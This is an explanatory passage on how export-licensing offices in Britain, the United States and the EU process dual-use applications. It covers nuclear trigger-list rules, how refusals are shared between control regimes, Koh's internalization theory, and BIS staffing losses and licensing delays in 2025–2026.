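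### Individual, global and general licences

To export one vessel to one customer, the company would apply for a standard individual licence, which normally lasts two years. If it regularly sold reactors to several customers, it might seek an open individual licence, which the EU calls a global licence. The company would name the goods and destinations, but would not always have to give quantities or end users in advance.

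The third kind is the general licence, which the government publishes for specified goods and destinations. Any company that meets the conditions can register and use it without the government making a decision about that company. A sale of the same vessel to Japan would probably qualify. Britain had 72 general licences in force in 2025.

British exporters made 14,849 applications for standard individual licences that year and 444 for open ones, and registered 1,192 times for the main type of general licence. These totals understate the importance of open and general licences, because each can cover many shipments.

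With a broad licence, the office judges a type of trade once and leaves the exporter to judge each customer. Its compliance officers then audit companies to check whether they followed the conditions. If the trade looks too risky for a broad licence, the office can require individual applications. In 2025 it issued 247 open individual licences and rejected 44 applications. An exporter has no formal right of appeal against such a rejection, because it can still apply for individual licences for the same goods.

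### Consulting other ministries

An American company selling the same vessel would face a more elaborate procedure than Britain's, which has fewer formal stages and works to a target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (15 CFR Part 750) gives BIS 90 calendar days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. The timetable implements Executive Order 12981 of 1995, which Congress codified in 2018, according to CSIS.

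| Stage | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First checks | BIS checks the classification and documents, then decides the case or refers it, by day 9 | Business department sorts the application; intelligence and technical teams check it |
| Other departments | Recommend approval or denial within 30 days of referral, by day 39 | Foreign Office, Ministry of Defence and specialist bodies give advice |
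| First disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee decides within 14 days; a department has 5 days to object | Business department meets its advisers if one recommends refusal |
| Second disagreement | Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes within 11 days; 5 days to object | No further stage in the published process |
| Third disagreement | Export Administration Review Board votes within 11 days; 5 days to appeal to the president | No further stage in the published process |
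| Overall time | 90 calendar days | Target: 70% of cases within 20 working days and 99% within 60 |

The American stages add up to exactly 90 days, which leaves no spare time. At the first stage of a dispute, the chair of the Operating Committee decides alone after considering the departments' views. The two higher bodies decide by majority vote. A Senate-confirmed appointee must sign a department's first written appeal, and the head of the department must sign the next, so a department will probably not take a dispute over one pesticide reactor very far.

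A department that objects must state its reasons and cite a legal basis. If it does not respond within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. This keeps cases moving, but a department with too few staff to respond in time loses its chance to object.

Specialist groups can discuss a case before the departments make their recommendations. The reactor would go to the Shield, a group chaired by the State Department that reviews exports that raise chemical or biological weapons concerns. A similar group handles nuclear items.

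An exporter may wait longer than the 90 days. The count excludes time when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer questions, officials are making a pre-licence check, or the United States is consulting another government or seeking assurances from it. Applications can also overrun the limit, and a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports of routine cases held indefinitely.

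British officials also leave out time spent waiting for the applicant, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls*. On the newer of their two computer systems, they count from the latest amendment to the application, so a correction in the fifth week restarts the count. The target has no legal effect in individual cases, and the office has met the 99% figure in only two years since adopting it in 2013.

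Each system has a weakness that matters for AI obligations. The American procedure guarantees security departments a way to challenge a decision, but it has many steps. In Britain, the business secretary can settle a disagreement quickly, but outsiders are less likely to learn of it.

### Conditions, refusal and appeal

The officer may decide to allow the sale only with restrictions. A licence for the reactor might require the buyer to keep it at a named site or accept a later inspection. American departments can recommend such conditions, and the exporter must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. A licence covers only the items, end use and parties in the application, and a false statement in the application makes the licence void from the start.

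Licence conditions can let a government approve a sale that it would otherwise refuse. They are much less useful if no one checks compliance, or if officials relax them without consulting the department that asked for them. GAO recommended that BIS consult the reviewing departments before changing conditions, and the Commerce Department agreed.

Before refusing, BIS sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny. The letter gives the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific concerns. It also identifies any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The company has 20 days to reply, and might offer to drop the trading company and deal directly with the pesticide maker. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter. The company then has another 45 days to appeal.

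In Britain, a senior official who had no part in the original decision considers the appeal and any new evidence. The office completed 91 appeals in 2025 and reversed four refusals. The low reversal rate could mean that the original decisions were sound, or that exporters struggle to rebut intelligence they cannot see.

Once a refusal stands, the government may notify its partners, so that another supplier consults it before approving essentially the same sale.

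### How a nuclear item changes the process

A frequency changer converts mains electricity, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, to another frequency so that a motor can run at a chosen speed. Factories use these devices in machine tools and other equipment. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, also need them.

The July 2023 edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers frequency changers that supply at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power, operate at 600 hertz or more, and control the frequency to better than 0.2%. A device that can't exceed 590 hertz is therefore off the list. According to its website, the group updated the list in July 2025, so an officer would need to check the newer text.

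Software makes some devices harder to classify than equipment such as a glass-lined tank. A manufacturer might sell a device whose hardware could reach 1,000 hertz but whose software limits it to 590. Under the guidelines, the government decides whether such a device meets the listed parameters, taking hardware and software limits into account. The group also controls software and encryption keys specially designed to raise an unlisted device to the listed performance. The officer may therefore have to classify the device separately from the software or key that unlocks it.

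If the device is on the dual-use list, the officer should obtain a statement from the end user of how and where it will be used, and an assurance that neither the device nor any copy of it will be used in a nuclear explosive activity or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle plant. If the buyer is in a country that does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain a promise that no one will send the device on to a third country without the supplier's consent.

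Officers also consider whether the recipient state has accepted safeguards (international inspection) on all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether it supports non-proliferation, and whether the buyer has taken part in illegal procurement. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation describes these as criteria for assessing risk, not conditions of supply, so a poor result on one counts against the sale but does not automatically prevent it.

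Much stricter rules apply if the manufacturer especially designed or prepared the frequency changer for gas centrifuges, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) then place it on the trigger list. The buyer's assurance is no longer enough, and the recipient government must formally assure the supplier that it excludes any use resulting in a nuclear explosive device. If the recipient is a non-nuclear-weapon state, it must normally have an agreement in force that places all its nuclear material under safeguards. It must also physically protect the items against theft.

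The trigger-list rules also apply after the device is delivered. Anyone who later receives it must give the same assurances as the first recipient, and retransfers of enrichment equipment need the original supplier's consent. For enrichment equipment, the recipient must be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in full compliance with its obligations, and must have reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. The supplier should also seek a legally binding undertaking from the recipient not to use the equipment to enrich uranium above 20%.

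Collecting these assurances takes time and involves people outside the licensing office. In Britain, the energy department obtains any documents required from other governments before making its recommendation. In the United States, the clock on an application stops while the State Department requests the assurances. According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), members endorsed a paper in 2016 on processing government assurances efficiently and completed a review of it in 2024. This suggests that the process has been persistently difficult.

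Officers can also assign an item to the wrong one of the two lists. Two frequency changers may have the same electrical performance and differ only in whether they were designed for centrifuges, which the officer has to infer from drawings, connectors and the customer's specification. If the officer gets this wrong, the agency can license an item on a company's signature when it should have required assurances between governments.

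For exports on the trigger list, a treaty adds to the ordinary licence by having the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect what happens at the destination, and the licensing officer can rely on those inspections. No comparable inspectorate exists for AI, so a licensing office that asked for similar assurances about chips or models would have to verify them another way or take them on trust.

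### Where officers have discretion

Two officers could agree on every fact about the reactor and still reach different decisions. Some of this discretion comes from the review policy, which sets their starting point. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why it deserves an exception, while case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. A government can change the policy without changing the control list. In January 2026, for example, the United States moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that met certain criteria, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

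Britain has eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, and some leave officials more discretion than others. On human rights, the government "will not grant a licence" if it finds a clear risk that the goods might be used for internal repression. On diversion, it promises only to "take into account" a set of factors, with no threshold at which it must refuse. Officials cite diversion more often than any other ground for refusal, although that criterion gives them the least guidance. In exceptional circumstances, ministers can also refuse a licence for reasons outside the eight criteria, if the sale might seriously harm Britain's international relations.

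Officials can also avoid a decision on the merits. BIS returns an application "without action" if it cannot correct deficiencies crucial to processing. The exporter may fix the problem and resubmit, but BIS treats the resubmission as a new application and restarts the review period. Returning an application this way is reasonable when a form lacks the buyer's address, but it can also let an office turn away a difficult case without defending a refusal.

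The State Department often returns arms export applications. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) reports an official's account of nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea. The department approved about 82%, denied three, and returned almost all the others because they were incomplete or it needed more information. The number of denials therefore leaves out almost all the applications that were not approved.

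### What approval rates measure

Britain and the United States refuse only a small share of licence applications. The British figures below cover standard individual licences, and the American ones cover applications to BIS. Transport Topics gives the American approval rate, and Marine Link gives the denial rate and the exact number of applications.

| | Britain, 2025 | United States, fiscal 2023 |
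| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 15,010 | 37,943 |
| Approved | 69% | 85% |
| Refused | 3% | 2% |
| Neither approved nor refused | 27% | About 13% |

The British figure in the last row combines goods that needed no licence (19%) with applications that exporters withdrew or officials stopped (8%). BIS returns applications both when they are deficient and when no licence is needed, so the American remainder probably contains a similar mixture. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, in data released at the request of a congressional committee, BIS combined the licences it had denied, revoked or returned into a single figure of 1,293.

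Refusal rates also depend on which applications are counted. The British annual report gives 3.6%, because it leaves out withdrawn and stopped applications and includes two smaller types of licence. The UK government's quarterly commentary gives 5%, because it also leaves out goods that needed no licence. Under that method the approval rate rises from 69% to 95%. Anyone comparing countries can easily mistake different counting methods for differences in strictness.

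A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that an office is lax. Companies that know the rules don't usually spend months on applications they expect to be refused. Some of the worst sales are abandoned earlier, when an exporter receives a letter of concern or its own compliance staff reject the customer. Others are changed during review, as when the Midlands company drops its intermediary, and then approved. Most trade in listed goods is legitimate, as the regimes assume. The Nuclear Suppliers Group treats cooperation as the principle and restriction as the exception, and says that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

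A high approval rate does not show that the approvals were right, because an office that approved every plausible application without checking would also have one. Rates for risky groups of buyers are more informative than an overall rate that includes thousands of routine sales to allies.

One such group is the foreign organisations that the United States names on its Entity List as needing special scrutiny. In its 2025 report, the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" applications, and says that administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the list, mostly for the Chinese technology companies SMIC and Huawei. Between April and December 2025, under the new administration, the agency granted 16. That is a very steep fall even allowing for the shorter period, and it shows how much the same agency's decisions can change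 with its political leaders. But the comparison leaves out how many companies applied in each period and what they wanted to ship. A licence for an ordinary component counts the same as one for an advanced chipmaking tool, so the totals alone cannot show which administration judged the risks better.

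## Keeping decisions consistent between countries

When a government refuses a licence to export a machine, the buyer can order a similar one from another country. If the second government approves the sale, the refusal has cost the first country's exporter a contract without keeping the buyer from getting such a machine. Officials call this undercutting. The control regimes try to limit it through denial notifications, in which a government tells its partners that it has refused a licence, and through rules on what those partners must do when they receive a similar application.

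### What an officer learns about a foreign refusal

How much a licensing officer learns about other countries' refusals depends on the item. The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list has two annexes for its more dangerous items, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. Under the regime's founding text as of July 2014, reprinted in *Basic Documents* (2015), governments should report each refusal to license an item in either annex individually to the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. The notice should include the stated end use, the reason for refusal, and the names and addresses of the consignee, any intermediaries and the end user.

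For the rest of the dual-use list, governments send only totals, twice a year. They give the destination country, the list entry, the number of licences refused, the quantity and the reason, but need not name anybody. An officer who reads that a partner refused two machine tools for a certain country cannot tell whether the buyer in the current application was involved.

Wassenaar notices cover a refused export only if it was bound for a non-member and the reasons for refusal were "relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement". Each government judges relevance for itself, so a government that refused a sale on human rights grounds might not report it.

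EU offices share refusals through a secure database, the Dual-Use e-System. According to the European Commission, member states reported 487 refusals in 2024, compared with 18,549 individual licences. British officials can also see EU refusals of essentially identical transactions when they license exports from Northern Ireland, where the EU's dual-use rules still apply.

An application can also end without a refusal, as when a British exporter withdraws it or BIS returns it without action. The Wassenaar duty applies to "licences denied", so a government need not report these cases even if its officials had serious doubts about the buyer. The duty in the European Union's dual-use regulation also covers licences that an office has annulled, suspended, revoked or substantially limited, and cases where the office has decided not to authorise the export. National officials were still discussing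 how to interpret this provision in 2024.

### The undercut rules compared

Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a member must consult the government that refused an export before licensing one that is "essentially identical". For equipment, this means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. The duty lasts until the refusal expires or that government rescinds it. The rule does not cover refusals under catch-all controls, which the group only encourages members to share.

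The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule in 1992, when it created its dual-use list. The group's account, circulated by the IAEA, describes procedures to ensure that before members approve a dual-use export, they consult any state that has given notice of refusing it. According to the *NSG FAQ*, the guidelines are meant to keep ordinary commercial competition from contributing to the spread of nuclear weapons.

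A nuclear refusal can also affect later decisions about different goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tells officers to consider whether another government has refused a transfer to the same end user. In its separate guidelines for trigger-list items, the group urges restraint in supplying sensitive nuclear technology to a state if more than one member has an active denial notification against entities there.

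Wassenaar members have no duty to consult each other before approving a sale. A government that approves a transaction essentially identical to one another member has refused must notify the other members, but only after it has issued the licence. The refusing government can then complain, but the notice comes too late for it to argue against the licence beforehand.

| Rule | Refusals covered | What the second government must do | How long a refusal counts | Deadline |
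| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia Group | Items on its chemical and biological lists, but not catch-all refusals | Consult before approving | Until it expires or the issuing government rescinds it | None in the guidelines |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Dual-use items on its list | Consult before approving | No period in the public guidelines | None in the public guidelines |
| Wassenaar | Sensitive and Very Sensitive items going to non-members | Notify all members after approving | Three years | Preferably 30 days after approval, at most 60 |
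| European Union | Valid refusals by other member states | Consult before deciding, and explain any approval to all members | While valid, with a review at least every three years | Reply within 10 working days; any extension may not exceed 30 |

None of the four gives the refusing government a veto.

### A machine tool refused in state A

Suppose a manufacturer in state A wants to sell a computer-controlled grinding machine to an engineering company in a country outside all the regimes. State A suspects the company makes parts for uranium centrifuges and refuses the licence on 2 March 2026. The company then orders an equivalent machine from a manufacturer in state B, whose licensing office is ready to decide on 1 June.

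If both states belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the machine is on its dual-use list, state B must consult state A before approving the sale. State A's officials can explain their suspicion, as far as they are willing to share intelligence, but state B may still approve. The two offices may also disagree about whether the machine is on the list. The control on machine tools depends partly on positioning accuracy, and the prescribed test requires the machine and the measuring equipment to stay at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours beforehand. If state B concludes that the machine falls short of the listed accuracy, it no longer has to consult state A.

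The Australia Group's lists cover chemical and biological items, so its rule would not help here. It would apply if the buyer had ordered a glass-lined chemical reactor.

If the two states share only Wassenaar membership and the machine is on the Sensitive List, state A should have notified its partners by 1 April, or by 1 May at the latest. State B can approve the sale on 1 June without speaking to state A. It must then notify all members, preferably by 1 July and no later than 31 July, when the buyer may already be using the machine. State B has nothing to report if it approves the sale more than three years after the refusal, or if the machine is on the dual-use list but in neither annex.

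A buyer could exploit the time allowed for sending notices by ordering from both countries at once. State B might then approve the sale in April, before it heard about the refusal.

If both states belong to the EU, state B's office must search for valid refusals before deciding. It finds state A's refusal and asks state A whether the two sales are essentially identical. If it asks on 1 June, state A has until 15 June to reply, leaving aside public holidays. If state A doesn't reply, state B may treat the sales as different. If state A says they are the same, state B can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the Commission and every other member state. Even a refusal from ten years earlier would count if state A had kept renewing it, though at the third review state A would have had to explain why it was keeping the refusal in force.

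If the machine is in state A, however, state B must consult state A under a separate article of the regulation, and an objection made within ten working days is binding. This rule applies to individual licences for all but a short list of friendly destinations. Under EU law, state A therefore has more power over the sale if the machine is on its territory than if it has already refused the buyer.

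### Meetings, papers and direct contact

Licensing offices influence one another through meetings as well as formal notices. At Wassenaar's Licensing and Enforcement Officers Meeting, officials exchange case studies and practical lessons, according to Wassenaar's secretariat. The meeting does not hear disputes over particular licences or make binding decisions. Canada chaired it in 2024 and was due to continue in 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes*, 2024). The Nuclear Suppliers Group holds a similar annual meeting of licensing and enforcement experts.

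EU officials meet far more often. Their Dual-Use Coordination Group met eight times in 2024, and a separate body on enforcement met six times. These meetings cover questions that two offices can reasonably answer differently, such as who counts as the exporter or how to treat goods that are in the EU only temporarily.

Wassenaar members had also agreed 25 best-practice papers by 2022. The paper on enforcement in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) is a non-binding collection of methods that different members already use. It encourages enforcement officials to keep up formal and informal exchanges with their counterparts abroad. They may share the results of visits to buyers and information about agents and consignees of concern. An officer in state B could therefore call a colleague abroad informally and learn the name that a half-yearly total leaves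 out, if national law allows the colleague to share it.

Training and software can spread working habits too. In September 2024 the EU held a seminar in Budapest on dual-use restrictions under its sanctions, back to back with a licensing seminar run by its research centre and the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The European Commission also offers a common electronic licensing system, which Latvia, Romania, Italy, Slovenia and Belgium's Walloon authorities used that year. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kyrgyzstan and Serbia, all outside the EU, expressed interest in it. An office that adopts the system probably also adopts some of the EU's procedure, because officers tend to follow the steps on the screen.

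### Koh's theory of internalization

In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), the international lawyer Harold Koh proposed an explanation for why governments follow international rules that no one can readily enforce. He described a "transnational legal process" in which governments and private actors interact and, in doing so, have to interpret a norm for the case in front of them. As they do this repeatedly, countries internalize the norm, building it into their statutes, procedures and habits. Koh distinguished compliance, in which a state follows a rule for a reward or to avoid a penalty, from obedience, in which it has accepted the rule as its own.

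In the grinding machine case, state B's officer could contact state A (interaction), and the two could settle whether the sales are essentially identical (interpretation). After enough such cases, the officer might search for foreign refusals as automatically as they check the buyer's address (internalization). Koh's theory does not fit exactly, because it explains obedience to law and the regimes create no legal duties. But most of the regimes' content reaches the officer as national law or office procedure, and the officer may not much care where a rule came from.

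A simpler explanation is that a government may consult others because it wants them to consult it in return, so that foreign competitors don't make the sales it has refused. Another is that it may follow the rules because a powerful state, usually the United States, rewards governments that comply and makes trouble for the rest.

Under all three explanations, offices would usually follow the rules, so routine compliance is weak evidence for any one of them. Cases where an office has a strong reason not to consult are more useful. If officials have internalized the rule, state B will consult even when its exporter could lose a large contract, state A is a small country, and a breach would probably stay secret. The habit should also survive a change of ministers. If national interest explains the behaviour, failures to consult should cluster around valuable contracts. If pressure explains it,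 they should cluster where the refusing state is weak or US officials have lost interest.

Testing this properly would require matching notified refusals with later applications in other countries, including the value of each contract and the outcome of each application. Governments have much of this information, but Wassenaar members treat what they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications. The public evidence mostly concerns whether states adopt the lists, and a state can adopt a list without applying it faithfully to a sale that is awkward to refuse.

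### How the theory fares on documented cases

The United States agreed to Wassenaar's 2013 control on intrusion software, but American companies objected and the government did not apply it. National interest explains that refusal well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the government then spent two rounds of talks getting the wording changed, when it could have left the control unapplied indefinitely. American officials seem to have acted as if they had to either apply the agreed text or amend it, which is roughly what Koh would predict.

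A footnote to Wassenaar's founding document records that Russia and Ukraine regard the list as a "reference list" to help in selecting dual-use goods. The footnote also named France until the 2009 plenary removed the reference at France's request. France may have come to accept the list as a commitment, but EU law already bound French exporters to a common dual-use list, so giving up the reservation required very little change from France.

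States that follow the rules from outside a regime are only limited evidence for Koh. No membership commitment binds them, but those that hope to join have a good reason to copy the lists whether or not their officials believe in them. Any state can declare that it will follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The declaration brings no rights or privileges, and the group does not check whether the state keeps to it, but it takes earlier adherence into account if the state later applies to join. The Australia Group's entry criteria, as set out in a WTO guide, include adopting its guidelines and controlling every item on its lists. Wassenaar also considers whether an applicant has used its lists as a reference.

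India, which is not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, undertook to follow the group's guidelines and strengthen its export controls, among other commitments. In an explicit exchange, the group's members agreed in 2008 to permit nuclear trade with India's safeguarded civilian facilities, even though India had tested nuclear weapons and had safeguards on only part of its programme. India later joined Wassenaar and became chair of its plenary in 2023. The rules may have become routine for Indian officials by then, but India still benefits from the 2008 decision, so its continued adherence does not show whether it would follow them without that incentive.

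The coalition formed to restrict exports to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits Koh's theory less well. Its 39 members adopted substantially similar controls, though four of them (Cyprus, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Taiwan) were outside Wassenaar. Besides Russia and Ukraine, five Wassenaar members did not take part (Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye). If years of meetings in Vienna had given members a shared view of dangerous exports, some of those five would probably have joined. Political alignment predicts the coalition's membership better, although Wassenaar's shared lists may have helped members write matching controls.

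Political leaders can also change outcomes without changing the lists. American approvals for companies on the Entity List fell steeply after the change of administration, and officers have reportedly faced political pressure over AI chips. Officials may still have classified the goods and consulted other departments in the usual way. The evidence that officials internalize shared lists and working methods is reasonably good, but it is much weaker for the final judgement about a buyer.

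### Limits on consistency

Secrecy protects intelligence and commercial information, and governments would probably share fewer refusals without it. But it also prevents outsiders from measuring how well the rules work. The European Commission publishes the number of refusals each year, but the public cannot see which buyers they concerned. Wassenaar's undercut notices are confidential, so nobody outside the governments can count how often one member approves what another has refused.

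Governments can also follow the same rule and reach different results. Wassenaar's founding document does not define "essentially identical". The Australia Group's definition is clearer, but a buyer could try to avoid it by ordering through a newly registered company, which would change the consignee. If a second state thinks the refused item is not on the list, its exporter may never apply for a licence, and no officer will have reason to check for the first state's refusal.

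No regime has a body that can review a national decision. The EU comes closest, because its consultation duty is binding law and the Commission could in principle sue a government that ignored the duty. But the consultation article gives the Commission no power to overturn a licence once the government has consulted and explained its decision.

Wassenaar's duties to report refusals and undercuts also do not apply to the EU's control-list entries for advanced AI chips, because Wassenaar has not adopted those entries. If Germany refused to export such a chip, a French office would have to consult Berlin before approving an essentially identical sale. A Japanese or South Korean office would have no such duty under Wassenaar and might not know about the refusal unless Germany chose to share it.

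## Staffing and capacity of licensing offices

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a 90-day limit for licence applications, and whether it can meet that limit depends on how many officers it has, what they know, and how much discretion their superiors give them.

An outsider can partly assess a licensing office's capacity by counting its licensing officers and technical specialists, calculating the average number of applications per person each year, and measuring how long decisions take. Officers also need intelligence about foreign buyers, software that keeps each application's records in one place, and enough contact with exporters to prevent unnecessary or defective applications. Most of the American figures below come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to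 Congress*.

| Measure | United States |
| --- | --- |
| Licensing staff | 218 funded positions in the whole licensing arm, fiscal 2024 |
| Technical specialists | — |
| Applications per position in the licensing arm | About 114 in 2013, about 174 in 2023 |
| Average processing time | 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 in 2024, 62 in 2025 |
| Access to intelligence | Reports on buyers sit on a classified website that few Defense and Energy staff can open |
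| Software | BIS and the reviewing departments work in different systems |
| Outreach | 35,516 telephone and email enquiries answered, fiscal 2025 |

The dash marks a missing figure. The later ratio sets the applications of 2023 against the positions of fiscal 2024.

### More applications, the same licensing staff

Between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, Congress roughly doubled BIS's funding and the agency's funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but its licensing arm barely grew. Export Administration, which reviews applications, writes the rules and works with other governments, went from 217 positions to 218. More than half of the agency's new positions (104 of 182) went to an office created to protect American communications technology from foreign adversaries, a task that has little to do with export licences. The enforcement arm grew from 171 positions to 247.

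Licence applications to BIS rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, from 24,782 to 37,943. BIS also added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, compared with 185 ten years earlier, and each addition creates licence requirements for companies that sell to that party. Some other work shrank, including requests to classify an item, which fell by a third.

These figures don't show that each officer had 53% more to do, because Export Administration also employs people who never handle a licence, and some applications are much harder than others. BIS took over certain firearms and related items from the State Department in March 2020, and an application to export a rifle sight presumably takes less study than one for a chipmaking tool.

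BIS could not show how many people it needed. It last made a multiyear plan for its whole workforce in 2016, meant to guide its budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of that plan in the budget requests for those years, and BIS officials could not confirm how the agency had used it because the employees who had worked on it had left. In a new assessment in March 2024, BIS called for more enforcement and technical experts, but it did not give GAO the model behind its numbers. The Commerce Department accepted a recommendation to write a long-term workforce plan.

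Poor software wastes some staff time at BIS and its partner agencies. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the Defense, Energy and State departments through a classified one. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified website, and Energy officials said they did not always know such a report existed. Reviewing officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application simply to start the dispute procedure, because BIS would then have to share more information. Better software could have prevented these disputes, which take up the time of more senior people.

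### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted figure for recent staff losses covers the whole Commerce Department, not just BIS. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) reports that the department shrank from 48,804 employees to 42,084 during 2025, a fall of 14%. Departures totalled 9,521, or 21% of the average workforce, but hiring partly offset them. In a letter to the department published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that it had "lost roughly 20% of its staff" and linked this to delays at BIS. Her figure is close to the rate of departures, not the net loss. BIS employed only about 1% of the department's staff, so the department's total is very weak evidence about licensing.

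Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), reprinted in Transport Topics, draws on interviews with more than 20 people and on data from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. The data showed that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19%. This implies a starting workforce of about 530, which agrees well with the auditors' earlier count of 585 funded positions and 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, or about 533 people in post.

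The reporters compared LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website with what their sources told them, and concluded that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. This estimate is less firm because the 218 were funded positions, some of them vacant, and the reporters counted departures without subtracting replacements.

The loss of experience may matter more than staff numbers. Ten of the twelve most senior posts in Export Administration changed hands between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and some were held by three people in that time. At least 13 senior officials left, retired or were forced out, and nine of them had worked at BIS for a decade or more. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Several of Bloomberg's sources said that an office that worked with allied governments on export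 controls had no staff left. A government would need such staff to negotiate shared AI controls and keep them consistent.

A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The same person said BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. Congress had raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement posts. BIS could therefore end up with more employees than in 2024 but fewer people deciding licences.

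BIS needs recruits to replace experienced officers, and the Commerce Department as a whole had fewer recruits. The number of Commerce employees on probation, most of whom are probably new hires, fell from 8,010 to 4,692 during 2025, though some of that fall reflects people completing probation. The departments that review BIS's cases also shrank, Energy by 15% and Defense by 9%. GAO does not report how many of those who left worked on export licences, but any loss of licensing staff would make it harder for those departments to object within their 30 days.

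### How long applications take

BIS reports that it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 in an average of 62 days. It calls this expeditious because the average was well under the 90-day limit and close to 2024's 60 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown in the last quarter. The average in fiscal 2023 was 38 days, so 22 of the 24 days of increase came before the 2025 departures and before the new administration took office. Critics who compare 2025 only with 2023, as Senate Banking Committee correspondence does, leave this out.

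The 62-day average covers only processed applications and omits those still waiting. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, decides 900 easy ones in 40 days each, and leaves the other 100 undecided. Its reported average will be 40 days, and will jump when it finally decides the hard cases, even if the office has become more efficient by then. Without the number and age of pending applications, the 62-day average is not enough to tell whether BIS had a backlog.

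Bloomberg reported another average, 76 days in the first half of 2025, from members of the Semiconductor Industry Association. It covered older-generation chips and cutting-edge circuits going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, so it does not measure how long BIS took to process licences for AI chips going to China or the Gulf. The person familiar with BIS's operations pointed out that semiconductors going to allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on an American blacklist, so these were probably not routine sales.

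Two of Bloomberg's sources said the number of licences processed fell by roughly 25% in 2025. The agency's total for 2025 is about 20% below the total for fiscal 2023. The difference may come from the choice of base year.

BIS's defenders have an explanation that fits the figures. According to the person familiar with its operations, applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, and the shutdown lasted 43 days. An office that received 15% fewer applications and processed none for 43 days would process about 25% fewer over the year.

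The shutdown fits the timing less well, because Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story from 1 August, reported that thousands of applications were already stalled two months before it began. One American official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. The delays may also have caused part of the drop in applications, because several exporters told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some sales when licensing became too unpredictable.

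### What exporters report

CSIS surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026. It received 41 responses, of which 31 were substantive, mostly from senior compliance staff at large companies. Of those who answered the question about average review times, 56% reported more than 180 days, including 33% who reported more than 300, and 22% reported times within the 90-day limit. These percentages would fit 27 answers, in which case the 56% represents 15 companies.

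The sample was unlikely to be typical of license applicants. CSIS distributed the survey through three industry associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% had more than 500 employees. CSIS acknowledges all of this and adds that it could not verify the answers or separate delays on sales to allies from delays on sales to countries of concern. The survey is good evidence that some large chip companies waited many months, but it does not show what the average applicant experienced.

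Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council. The council represents American companies that do business with China, so its members feel restrictions on that trade most directly. The survey had 31 respondents, and fewer answered some of the questions. Two-thirds reported licences pending for at least three months, and 31% reported licences pending for one to two years. A company with one old application and many quick approvals would still count towards these figures. Zheng treats three months as a breach of the statutory limit, but time that BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant does not count towards that limit, so some of these cases may have been within it.

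Zheng does not discuss the limits of the sample, and some companies may have answered both surveys. One of her findings is more robust than the rest because it compares two answers from the same companies. Only 30% thought that BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, while 47% thought the other export control agencies did. A respondent who disliked export controls in general would probably have rated both BIS and the other agencies poorly.

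Exporters also found BIS harder to reach. Soon after becoming head of the agency in March 2025, Jeffrey Kessler urged staff to limit communications with companies, and he later asked them to enter all meetings on a spreadsheet, according to Marine Link. In the CSIS survey, 8% of respondents called BIS "very responsive" and 38% called it somewhat or very unresponsive. Several companies had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, which smaller exporters are less able to afford.

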